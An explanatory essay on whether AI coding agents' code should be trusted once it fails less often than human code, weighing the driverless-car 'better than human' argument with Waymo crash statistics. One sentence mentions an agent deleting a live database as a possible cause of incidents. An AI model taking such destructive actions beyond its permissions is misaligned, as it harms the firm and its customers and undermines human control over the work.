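# AI-written code, the "better than human" standard and the comparison with self-driving cars

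## What is handed over when an AI system writes code?

A coding agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that reads a program's source files, runs commands and tests, and proposes changes to the program or makes them itself. Anthropic's Claude Code is a well-known example. Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly completed the line that a person was typing. An agent takes a request in ordinary English and returns finished work, sometimes after running for hours by itself. Software firms have adopted agents quickly, and engineers disagree about how closely people should keep checking the results. One argument compares AI-written code to driverless cars. If society accepts the cars because they crash less than human drivers, perhaps it should accept AI-written code once that code fails less often than human code.

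Whether the comparison with self-driving cars holds depends partly on what people hand over to the AI system. Writing code is one of several steps between a request and a running program, and AI agents now take part in nearly all of them.

### The path of a change

Engineers work in changes, each of which is one proposed edit to a codebase, anything from a corrected word to thousands of new lines. They usually submit a change as a pull request, where colleagues can compare the old and new text and comment on it. (Some firms call this a "merge request", and Google calls it a "changelist".) Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to cancel an order within thirty minutes.

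The work starts with a specification, a statement of what the software should do. "Within thirty minutes" leaves open whether the clock starts at the order or at the payment, and what happens if the warehouse has already packed the parcel. Human engineers and AI agents both settle some of these questions by asking and some by guessing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own model, Claude, describes engineers giving Claude underspecified problems, supplying the goal but no longer the method. Each time the agent fills a gap, it makes a small decision about the product, and perhaps nobody at the shop knows there was a decision to make.

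Next, the agent writes the code. It searches for the files that handle orders and payments, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. A mistake in the code is a fault, even if it has not yet done harm. For example, the new button might refund a customer twice if she presses it twice. A fault that an attacker can exploit is also a vulnerability, such as one that lets anyone cancel a stranger's order by changing the order number in the web address.

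Tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. Agents commonly write tests along with the code and keep editing until the tests pass. But a test covers only what its author thought of. If an agent assumed that the thirty minutes run from payment, it will write both the code and the test on that assumption, and the test will pass. Because the author and the checker share a cause of error, their mistakes occur together more often than chance predicts. Engineers call these correlated errors. People who test their own work have this problem too, which is one reason for the step that follows.

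In code review, a second engineer reads the proposed change and approves it, rejects it or asks for revisions. A reviewer looks for faults, and also asks whether the change suits the design of the whole and whether the next person will be able to follow it. Agents have moved into this step as well. At Anthropic an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they can go in, and the company estimates, looking back, that such a review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Elsewhere the reviewer is often the author. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, in which 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

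Merging adds the approved change to the main copy of the codebase, which everyone else then builds on. A person can do this, or a script can do it once the tests pass. Most large services then use a staged release, in which the firm gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps one in a hundred, and widens that share if nothing breaks. Monitoring tools automatically track figures such as errors or failed payments while the software is in use, and set off an alarm when a figure leaves its normal range. Engineers can then order a rollback, which restores the earlier version.

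An escaped fault is one that passes every check and reaches users. An incident is an outage, loss, breach or injury in use. It can be caused by an escaped fault or by an agent's own action, such as deleting a live database. Agents also help fix the problems behind incidents. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude had isolated the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix.

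Software is somewhat more forgiving than a car because a bad change can be rolled back. But *AI Code Is Self-Driving?*, a post on a programmer's personal blog, argues that a reversible change can still be hard to reverse, since other code soon comes to depend on it. And if somebody has already copied customer records, restoring last week's version of the shop's software doesn't undo that.

### Four degrees of delegation

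Delegation means letting an AI system carry out work without a person checking each result. It comes in degrees, and a firm can choose one degree for its payment system and another for an internal dashboard. Four are worth telling apart:

1. Accepted suggestions. A tool proposes a line or a few lines at a time, and the programmer reads each one and keeps or discards it.
2. Reviewed changes. An agent produces a whole change, usually with its tests, and a person reads it before it merges.
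3. Spot-checked changes. Changes merge when the tests pass, and people read a sample of them, or only those that touch sensitive parts such as logins and payments.
4. Unread code. People set the goal and watch how the software behaves, and no person reads the code. A few companies already work this way.

A programmer who accepts an AI system's suggestions hands over little more than the typing. When agents write whole changes, they also make many of the small decisions that the specification left open. When people only spot-check those changes, they also hand over the judgement that a particular change is fit to merge. If nobody reads the code, the firm also loses having someone on staff who knows how the program works.

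*AI Code Is Self-Driving?* offers a finer scale of six levels, modelled on those that the engineering body SAE defines for automated driving. Its most useful distinction is between two levels of review. At one level, a person reviews continuously and picks the implementation. At the next, the person judges only whether the change does what it should and no longer reads every line. The surveys suggest that a lot of review is of the lighter kind. According to Inc. Russia, 82% of LeadDev's respondents said that staff still manually review most or all AI-written code. Yet 58% grasp only the general intent of that code, and 11% mainly check that it runs and passes its tests, which adds little to what an automatic merge would have done.

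People can also move from one degree of handover to another without deciding to. Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years' experience who writes about AI tools, used to draw a firm line between "vibe coding", in which the user never looks at the code, and "agentic engineering", in which a professional uses agents without lowering their standards. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line of his agents' code, even for software that other people will use. He expects an agent to get routine jobs right, such as creating a web address that runs a database query and returns the results. He compares this to relying on another team's image-resizing service without reading its source code. He is still somewhat uneasy, because each time an agent succeeds without review, he becomes more likely to trust it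 with a job where he shouldn't.

### How much code AI systems write

The most widely circulated figures come from AI companies. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, said that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026 and that engineers approve it. The share had been 50% the previous autumn and, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, 25% in October 2024. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the filing for Anthropic's stock-market flotation gives a figure of more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026.

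Both companies sell coding tools and produced their own figures, and they measured different things. Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders had quoted 90% or more, a looser estimate that included scripts and experimental code. The flotation filing counts "contributions". Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company does not define the word there and concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Some of the apparent rise from 80% to 90% may therefore be due to a change of unit. Outsiders have doubted such claims before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*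 argued that this had not come true even at Anthropic.

Figures from elsewhere are lower and older. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of about 30% for Microsoft in April 2025, and a paper in *Science* that estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a Sonar survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. It also notes that the share for the whole industry has not been measured.

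None of these percentages measures how much a firm has delegated. A firm whose agents write 95% of its code, but whose engineers read every change, has delegated less than a firm whose agents write 20% of its code without anyone reading it. A better measure would be the share of changes that reach users unread. Google's wording implies that this share is zero for its AI-generated code, although "approved" can mean anything from a close reading to a glance. Anthropic says that its engineers direct and review Claude's work, but as Infobae observes, the filing does not state how much generated code reaches production without human edits.

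Evidence from other firms suggests that people were still doing most of the checking in early 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined work records from 718 firms and found that agents helped engineers produce code faster, but review then became the bottleneck. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49% after firms introduced agents, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for revision nearly doubled. By March 2026, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, yet agents accounted for only 10.8% of merge requests and 23.3% of review comments. Review would hardly have slowed the work down if people had stopped reading the code. Data from LinearB, a vendor of productivity software, also suggest that people were still checking agents' work. ETN's *Tekoäly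 kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that the best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' changes within 30 days and 92% of people's, while the weaker ones merged only 37% of agents' changes.

Pichai has since cooled on the 75% figure. In an October 2026 interview he called it "like meaningless" because AI now influences all the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He preferred to talk about results. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* quotes him as saying that in the four weeks after the launch of Argon, Google's newest model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rolled back about a third fewer. These figures concern reliability, but they are again self-reported, cover a very short period, and don't show how much of the code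 anyone read.

### Reliability, knowledge and responsibility

People who argue about AI-written code tend to treat three questions as one: whether the code is more reliable than human-written code, whether anyone can know that it is, and who is responsible when it fails.

Reliability is judged against a human baseline, which is the error rate of the people who would otherwise do the same work, with their usual checks in place. An engineer's first draft is full of faults that colleagues and tests remove, so a fair comparison includes the checks on both the agent's work and the engineer's. Measured fault rates exist, but they are contested.

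A defect rate can also be low without anyone knowing it. Only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their companies track defects found after release, according to Inc. Russia, and 24% said their companies do not measure how well review works. A company that doesn't measure these things cannot tell whether its agents do better than its engineers. Reading the code is a weak substitute for counting defects, since Kerner reports that only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

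Accountability means being identifiable and having to explain what happened, bear the consequences and repair the harm. Liability is the part that courts and regulators enforce through damages, fines or criminal penalties. ETN notes that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see it through review, and a change that has no owner before release is unlikely to get one after an incident.

An AI system's fault rate is separate from the question of who answers for its faults. Suppose the shop's agent makes half as many faults as its engineers would have made, but one of those faults lets a stranger cancel an order for medicine. The customer wants an explanation and a remedy, and the agent's lower fault rate provides neither. An engineer who signs for every change is accountable for all of them, however bad they are.

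Those who favour more delegation argue that the amount of harm software does is what matters to the people it can harm. On this view, once agents cause less harm than engineers, insisting on human control causes more harm than it prevents. They take this standard from driverless cars, where it is called positive risk balance and requires an automated system to cause less total harm than the people it replaces.

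Their opponents hold that people trust engineers partly because they make few errors, but also because others can question, blame, sue and dismiss them. A coding agent has no professional reputation to lose and, as Willison puts it, "can’t take accountability for what it’s done". They conclude that people must keep control of the code even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than engineers do.

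## Why might better than human be good enough?

Those who favour more delegation don't need to claim that AI-written code is good. They need only claim that it is, or soon will be, better than the code it replaces. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Human-written code has never been free of faults, even after review and testing.
2. Nobody can offer perfect code, so the real alternative to AI-written code is human-written code.
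3. We should judge the harm that an option does by comparing it with the harm that the alternatives would do.
4. So if AI-written code has a lower error rate than human-written code, a firm is justified in switching to it.

### From cars to code

Programmers argued that self-driving cars need only be better than human drivers long before they made the same argument about their own work. In 2016 the programmer Yevgeniy Brikman answered a Twitter joke in which a man listed gadgets that mostly work, such as his printer and wifi, and added sarcastically that his self-driving car would be perfect. Brikman at first agreed, because he knew how shoddy most code is. Then he considered that the alternative is human drivers, and that he himself pays attention to the road only "often". Nearly 1.3 million people die in road crashes each year. He expected programmers' errors to kill some people too, but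 far fewer.

Positive risk balance dates from 2017, when a German government ethics commission made it a condition for licensing automated driving, as Koopman and Widen report in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024).

That same year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios from their report, *The Enemy of Good*. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios,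 and early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the near term in most.

These are outputs of a model, and they depend heavily on the assumption that cars get safer by being driven. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the benefit of the 10% rule at thousands of lives over fifteen years and possibly hundreds of thousands over thirty, so most of it comes late, after the cars have improved. I​t is not obvious that code works this way. An agent can write changes for years while engineers read every one, and their corrections probably teach its developer more than unread code would. Kalra herself stopped short of recommending the 10% rule. She feared that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between". (Her husband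 was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the report.)

For code, the fullest recent statement of this argument is *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), by the Danish programmer Mark Seemann. He was responding to Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on readable code and had announced in July that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote, relying on a battery of tests instead. Seemann first asked how Martin could know that the code was correct, then reflected that reading code had never guaranteed this either. Reviewers miss things, and programmers who write careful tests still forget the test that mattered. Seemann concludes that demanding perfection from AI systems "sets a bar we human programmers never cleared". He sees no inherent barrier to AI meeting the lower standard of being better than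 human, but does not claim that it has done so.

The developer Randy Ng goes further with what he calls the Waymo Rule, after the company that runs driverless taxis. According to *AI Code Doesn't Need to Be Perfect*, a summary of his argument, Ng thinks that Waymo's cars earned trust by crashing less than people do, and that programmers should likewise ask whether an AI system's code is more reliable than what they would have written themselves. Ng used to favour formal verification, or proving mathematically that code behaves as intended, but dropped it because he now trusts recent models to be right most of the time. He still requires the code to pass automatic checks before it is relied on, including a limit on its complexity and a test that generates hundreds of cases to try to break a stated rule.

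Hardly anyone disputes that human code has faults. Whether to judge harm by comparison is more contested, and both sides have appealed to drug trials. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, presents two such appeals. A neurosurgeon argues that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving patients the placebo, and that driverless cars have reached that point. A writer with a forthcoming book on driverless cars replies that a drug company whose trial killed people could not excuse itself by saying that people die of cancer anyway. Several of Schneier's readers objected that trials do work by comparison, since what counts is whether more people die with the drug than without it. I think they are right about the arithmetic, but patients in a trial have agreed to take part, unlike pedestrians or the customers of a bank that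 starts to release code no person has read.

### Better than whom?

"Human" covers people with very different error rates. The average American driver has about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and Koopman (2023) told Congress that this figure includes drunk and distracted drivers. In a later talk, Koopman (2024) linked 28% of road deaths to alcohol and 26% to speeding. A self-driving car could therefore beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober driver who keeps to the speed limit. The average for engineers likewise includes new graduates and people rushing to finish on a Friday evening. A bank that would have given its payment code to a specialist would not get more reliable code from an agent that beats the average engineer but not the specialist.

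Ng's comparison with the person who would otherwise have done the task is better because it describes what would have happened without the AI. But it requires programmers to judge code they only imagine having written, and according to the summary of his rule, nobody can measure the difference properly without shipping both versions. Ethan Mollick, in *The Best Available Human Standard*, suggests comparing an AI system with the best person available to help. For a small charity with no security expert, that may be a volunteer who built the website from a tutorial, so an agent could meet the standard there but not at the bank.

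The human baseline also includes the usual checks on an engineer's work, which can reverse the comparison. Suppose 20% of an engineer's first drafts are faulty and a reviewer catches three quarters of those, so 5% of all drafts are still faulty after review. An agent whose unreviewed changes are faulty 10% of the time has half the engineer's fault rate before review, but twice the rate after it.

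A comparison that looks fair can still attribute an improvement to the wrong cause. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that are 10% safer than the existing fleet only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Human drivers with the same brakes would have been safer than the computer. They call this a "risk subsidy". A software firm could easily create one by adopting agents and buying better testing tools in the same month. Its fault rate would fall and the agents would get the credit, even though its engineers would have made even fewer faults using the new tools without the agents.

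The argument leaves out two options. A firm can have the agent write the code and an engineer read it, or have the engineer write it and the agent look for faults. If either arrangement does less harm than an unsupervised agent at an acceptable cost, then comparing the alternatives favours keeping the engineer, even when the agent alone does better than the engineer alone.

### Which tasks, and how serious a fault?

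Agents can have a lower overall fault rate than engineers and still be worse at every kind of work. Suppose a firm's engineers make 500 routine changes, of which 2% are faulty, and 500 hard ones, of which 8% are faulty. That is 50 faults in 1,000 changes, or 5%. Its agents make 900 routine changes, of which 3% are faulty, and 100 hard ones, of which 13% are faulty. That is 40 faults in 1,000 changes, or 4%. The agents' overall rate is lower only because they did more of the easy work, and a manager who gave them the hard work too because of that rate would get more faults.

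The choice of roads can also make a self-driving car look safer than it is. According to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a car that stays on the safe roads will look good against a statewide average.

Counting faults also treats them as equal. Seemann separates benign errors, which a firm can fix once it finds them, from serious ones. A misaligned button is benign, and so is a wrongly calculated discount if the shop refunds the difference. His serious examples include the loss of a NASA spacecraft that cost $327.6 million and a radiotherapy machine that gave patients lethal overdoses. Suppose a benign fault costs $1,000 and a serious one $500,000. If one of the engineers' 50 faults is serious, the total is $549,000. If two of the agents' 40 faults are serious, the total is $1,038,000,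 nearly twice as much despite there being fewer faults.

A firm can allow for serious faults in AI-written code if it knows which ones to expect. In *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, Ivan Gavran doubts that it does. He argues that people can anticipate one another's mistakes and judge how much testing is enough, but an agent's mistakes may be stranger, so agents should have to provide much stronger evidence than a human programmer would.

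### More changes, more faults

Agents are also fast, so a firm that adopts them may make many more changes. Suppose its engineers made 1,000 changes a month and 5% were faulty, introducing 50 faults. If its agents make 2,000 changes a month and 4% are faulty, they introduce 80. Each change is less likely to be faulty, but the firm's users meet 60% more faults. To keep the total at 50, the agents' fault rate would have to fall to 2.5%.

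Human code is the real alternative for only half of those 2,000 changes. The first thousand replace work that engineers would have done, which reduces the number of faults by 10. Nobody would have written the second thousand without the agents, so all 40 of their faults are additional. RAND's model allows for the equivalent effect on the road, where driverless cars may change how much people travel. If cars were 10% safer per mile and people travelled 20% further, deaths would rise by 8%.

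A defender of the argument can reply that the extra changes add features that customers wanted or repair old faults, so it makes no sense to count their harm and ignore their benefit. The reply is sound, but whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how harmful the faults are. Let *b* be the average benefit of a change and *c* the average harm of a fault. The engineers produce a net benefit of 1,000*b* − 50*c* and the agents 2,000*b* − 80*c*. The agents come out ahead if 1,000*b* is greater than 30*c*, which means that the average fault must do less harm than about 33 changes do good. That is plausible for an internal dashboard but much less so for software that controls a radiotherapy machine. The extra changes are also likely to be worth less than the first thousand if the firm was already doing its most valuable work first. The firm may also collect most of the benefit while its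 customers bear most of the harm.

Total harm does not necessarily rise with the number of changes. Pichai reported a drop in rollbacks after Argon's launch. Even if he meant rollbacks per change, total rollbacks fell by about 13% despite the extra changes. But a rollback happens only when somebody notices a problem, so the figure leaves out faults that nobody has found.

### What a lower total leaves out

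If the premises hold for a particular task, accounting for severity and volume, switching to the agent reduces expected harm. One terrible mistake by an agent is then no more reason to ban agents than one by an engineer is to ban engineers, and people who insist on perfection should have to say how much harm the delay will cause.

The "better than human" standard does not settle who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated cars halve road deaths, but that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept this, even with fewer deaths overall. Software can shift harm in the same way. An online shop's coding agents might halve the number of faults, but most of those left could be in the parts of the site that blind customers depend on. A defender of the standard can partly fix this by adding a condition that no group may end up worse off, as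 a European Commission report on automated vehicles recommends for road users.

Responsibility is harder to add to the comparison because it isn't an amount of harm. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each dramatic crash people will ask whether a human driver would have done better, regardless of the averages. Customers could ask the same about a coding agent if it harmed them by making a mistake that any competent engineer would have avoided. Brikman left open who would be responsible when a driverless car crashed. Ten years later, Seemann asks the same question about code that no human wrote, and expects courts to hold whoever approved the release responsible.

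## Are driverless cars safer than people, and was that enough?

Nearly all the evidence that driverless cars crash less than human drivers comes from one company, Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project and now operates in several American cities. The latest figures, which Waymo (2026) announced in September, run to the end of June 2026, when its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

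Over that distance, Waymo counts 0.01 crashes per million miles in which somebody was seriously injured or killed. It estimates 0.21 for human drivers in the same places, so its rate is 95% lower. Its rates are 82% lower both for crashes with any reported injury (0.67 against 3.77) and for crashes that set off an airbag (0.29 against 1.61). Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes and 180 injury crashes. At the estimated human rates, they would have had about 58 and 1,020. Waymo's count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

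### How Waymo works out the human rate

Waymo produces this comparison itself, but the law decides which crashes it must report. Since 2021 the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to file reports on crashes that involve automated driving. Waymo publishes a list of the reports it used, so other researchers can repeat the count. Human drivers file nothing so complete, and Waymo has to build their rate, which it calls the benchmark, in several steps:

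1. It takes police crash records from the counties where it operates, keeping passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice, once for each driver.
2. It divides that number by the miles that people drove on the same types of road.
3. It weights the result by area, because people crash more in dense districts. If Waymo drives a tenth of its miles downtown, the downtown crash rate makes up a tenth of the benchmark.
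4. It corrects for crashes that nobody told the police about. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 police records stand for 100 real crashes. Waymo applies this correction to the figure for all injury crashes, but not to serious injuries or airbags.
5. It calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the number of crashes observed. Three serious crashes are consistent with a long-run average of anything from about 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so luck cannot explain the gap.

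The fourth step, the correction for unreported crashes, favors the cars by raising the human crash rate. Without it, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit every city. People also crash more late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

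### Do other methods agree?

In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) applied much the same method to the first 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. The paper was peer-reviewed, but Waymo staff are among its authors.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, has worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. In the second, which covered 25 million miles, they led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the second study compared Waymo with people driving cars from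 model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car on the road. Newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage, and this largely answers Koopman and Widen's worry about a risk subsidy in this case. Waymo lists the second study as still under peer review.

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written descriptions of automated-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. This avoided having to estimate how many crashes people fail to report. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Of the crashes that met it, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles.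 Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The study is a preprint, relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and depends heavily on judgements about what a reasonable person would do.

For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The rates behind the two percentages are very different, though:

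| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis: Waymo / people | IIHS's analysis: Waymo / people |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.25 / 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.31 / 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.39 / 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0 / 1.42 |
| All cities studied | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.28 / 1.49 |

In San Francisco, the crash rate for human drivers is five times as high in Waymo's analysis as in the IIHS study. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the difference, and weighting by area probably explains most of the rest. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the districts it serves most, whereas the IIHS study uses an average for the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate is lower in the IIHS study, partly because that study leaves out minor cases, such as a person who complained of pain but then left the scene. If Waymo's higher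 figure for its own cars is compared with the lower IIHS figure for people, Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. The periods in that comparison don't match, and the definitions favour the human drivers.

Waymo's results vary more between cities when all crashes are counted, including those that only damage property. Its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests this gap may reflect inconsistent police reporting. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, though this was based on a small number of miles.

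### Deaths, drivers and empty cars

None of these studies can show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, points out that this death rate is higher than the American average of one per 80 million miles. But two deaths are far too few to establish that Waymo's cars are more deadly, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% of the national average to four and a half times it.

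Raifman's comparison also measures deaths in two different ways. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so the miles of both cars in a two-car crash are included. If one of those cars is a Waymo, Waymo's tally counts the whole death against Waymo. Raifman agrees that Waymo hasn't driven enough for a clear answer, and Koopman estimates that it would need about two billion miles. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, accepts that there is too little mileage to judge deaths alone. Another death followed in August 2026. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

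Waymo does have indirect evidence about deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a simulation tests only the situations its designers knew to include.

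Critics also object that the benchmark, like the national average, includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it measures how people do drive rather than how well they could. Teoh and colleagues say it is legitimate to ask how driverless cars compare with either standard. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the existing level of safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Even if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the benchmark, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

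Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that the comparison is also unfair because Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, while people also use faster roads. Both Waymo and IIHS leave freeways out of the human figures, which partly addresses his objection. But the figures still include other fast roads, and in the IIHS data 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Liu would also like controlled experiments that vary the weather and the road, because Waymo decides what information to share beyond what the law requires. Waymo points to the crash and location data on its website.

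A robotaxi also spends much of its time empty, when a crash can't injure anyone inside it. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Four fifths of those crashes injured nobody, compared with just over half of the crashes with someone in the car. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is good evidence that the cars crash less, but some of the drop in injuries could still come from carrying fewer people.

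Driverless cars also add traffic when they drive empty or attract new passengers. Waymo argues on its website that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. That calculation is wrong, and the true threshold could be higher or lower. If Waymo's cars have a fifth of the human crash rate, each mile they take over from a human driver offsets the risk from four extra driverless miles. But if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the trip replaces no human driving and adds risk.

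There are two more doubts about what produced this record. Remote staff help the cars in confusing situations, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that no company should claim its car is safe without disclosing how much remote help it gets. Waymo says that the German auditor TÜV SÜD found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The software also changes often. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since 100 million good miles with an old version prove little about a new one. Waymo replies that splitting the record by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that it tests and reviews each version before release. The crash record supports Waymo's internal checks, but confidence in any particular version still depends partly on the checks themselves.

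Waymo's record also doesn't apply to other companies. Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path, and General Motors closed Cruise the following year. The IIHS researchers counted 50 crashes by Cruise's cars that a person would probably have reported, but they couldn't tell whether that was many or few without knowing the mileage.

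### Why fewer crashes may not be enough

Even if Waymo is right on every disputed point, it would have shown only positive risk balance, which Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue is just one of several conditions. Their school-bus example is meant to show that people also care who bears the risk. In a milder example from the researcher Noah Goodall, cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives but moves danger from people who benefit from the ride to people who don't. Koopman and Widen would forbid any such increase in risk for vulnerable groups.

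They also think a good average safety record cannot excuse a negligent act. A person who saves a thousand lives, they write, does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". Similarly, if a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, a court that applied the ordinary rules for drivers would judge what the car did, regardless of how many lives the rest of the fleet had saved.

Some harm follows a pattern that the maker could remove. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, where every remaining death happens because a car rolls through a stop sign. These cars are much better than human drivers, but they look needlessly dangerous compared with the same cars with the fault repaired. Regulators already tend to order companies to fix particular defects even if a car's overall record is good.

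Finally, every car in a fleet has the same driver. Suppose 1,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling on a given day. On average one of them will stall, and other traffic will go around that car. If 1,000 cars share a fault that appears on one day in a thousand, the average is the same, but all of them stall at once. In 2024 Koopman and Widen listed a power cut that disabled traffic lights as one event that might cause this. San Francisco had such a power cut in December 2025, and Zipper describes Waymo's cars stopping in place and blocking major intersections. Forecasts that treat each crash as independent would miss an event like that.

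In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman turns these points into a general rule. He would set a minimum standard for each aspect of safety and require a fleet to meet all of them, so that doing well on one could not make up for falling short on another. He would allow the cars on the road once they met every standard, even if they weren't perfect.

Koopman accepts that the rule might save somewhat fewer lives at first. In his starker version of the school-bus example, annual American road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a schoolchild hit by a driverless car speeding through a red light. He predicts that the public would reject such cars, and he is probably right. But a defender of positive risk balance can reply that banning them would bring back 40,000 deaths a year, some of them children's, and that public anger doesn't justify accepting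 those deaths. The two sides really disagree only when nobody can repair the fault quickly, since otherwise both can demand the repair.

Waymo's record meets some of these conditions better than others. There is little sign that Waymo has moved risk onto people outside the car. Its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the benchmark predicts, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. In the smaller IIHS sample, the rate for cyclists was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on three crashes. Figures for such broad groups could still hide a problem for a narrower one, such as children near schools.

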